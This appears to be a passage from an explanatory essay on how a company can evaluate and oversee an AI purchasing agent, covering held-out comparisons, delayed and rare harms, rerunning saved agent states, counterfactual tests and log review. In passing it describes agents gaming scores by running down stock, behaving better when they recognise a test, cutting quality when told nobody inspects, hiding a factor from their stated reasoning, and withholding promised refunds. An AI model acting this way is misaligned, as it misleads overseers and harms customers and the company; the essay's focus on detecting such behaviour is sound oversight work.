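The comparison will be misleading if the agent's purchases affect the other sites. When the agent moves its orders elsewhere, an old supplier might raise its prices for the 40 held-out sites. Part of the agent's apparent savings would then come from higher costs at those sites. The company could hold out whole regions instead, but sites in one region share weather and wages. With ten regions of 20 sites and a correlation of 0.1 between sites in a region, the smallest detectable difference rises from about 5 to at least 8. In practice, it would be larger still with only two regions held out.

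An agent could also raise its score by letting stocks run down in December, which lowers this year's costs and raises next year's. The company should count the stock and continue the comparison into the second year, or longer if it suspects slower effects. For example, if the agent saves money with cheap air filters that damage the ventilation in their third year, all 160 sites could look excellent after one year.

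Rare harms are even harder to detect. If a cheap heater starts a fire at 1% of sites each year, there is a 20% chance that none of the 160 sites has a fire during the trial. Reviewing purchases in advance may be the only practical protection. A fire engineer could probably judge the heater in an afternoon.

Even a clear saving would be limited evidence about the agent's judgement. The company would have 160 measurements of one purchasing policy, chosen in one year, so the agent might have been lucky in choosing it. Using copies of the agent would not solve this, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. A sensible company might let the policy continue provisionally, keep the 40 sites as they are, and still require approval for the agent's next major change.

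### What an agent's overseer can test

The company has some tools that evaluators of social programmes lack. It can save the agent's memory and instructions before a decision, then run the agent 1,000 times from that point. If the agent wrongly chooses the cheap heater in 50 of those runs, a good choice in the real run was partly luck. McCord could not rerun the Cambridge-Somerville programme from 1939 to see whether its counsellors would give the same advice again.

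The overseer can also change one fact and leave everything else the same. For example, Farquhar and colleagues changed a loan applicant's nationality and saw the loan decision change. The company could change a supplier's name, or tell the agent that nobody will inspect the filters. If the agent then buys worse filters, the company has found a serious problem before any filters wear out.

Testing many copies makes rare behaviour easier to find. If 3,000 independent runs contain no fraudulent order, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of runs with one at about 1 in 1,000 for similar situations. But an agent may recognise a test and behave better during it, and the test situations may leave out whatever would lead it to misbehave in real use. Saving the state is harder when the agent depends on websites and people that the overseer can't copy.

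Overseers can read far more records about an agent than anyone could collect about a human manager, and they can use other AI systems to search them. This is how Andon Labs discovered that a profitable agent had not paid promised refunds. Reading records also has limits, since the loan model used nationality without mentioning it in its text.

All these methods can reveal bad behaviour early, which may save years of waiting. But they show what the agent would do, and the company also needs to know how well its purchases will perform. If a thousand runs choose the same air filter, they provide no more evidence of its durability than one run. If nobody has used that filter for three years, a simulation of its wear is only a forecast, and someone still has to install the filters and wait to see how well they last.
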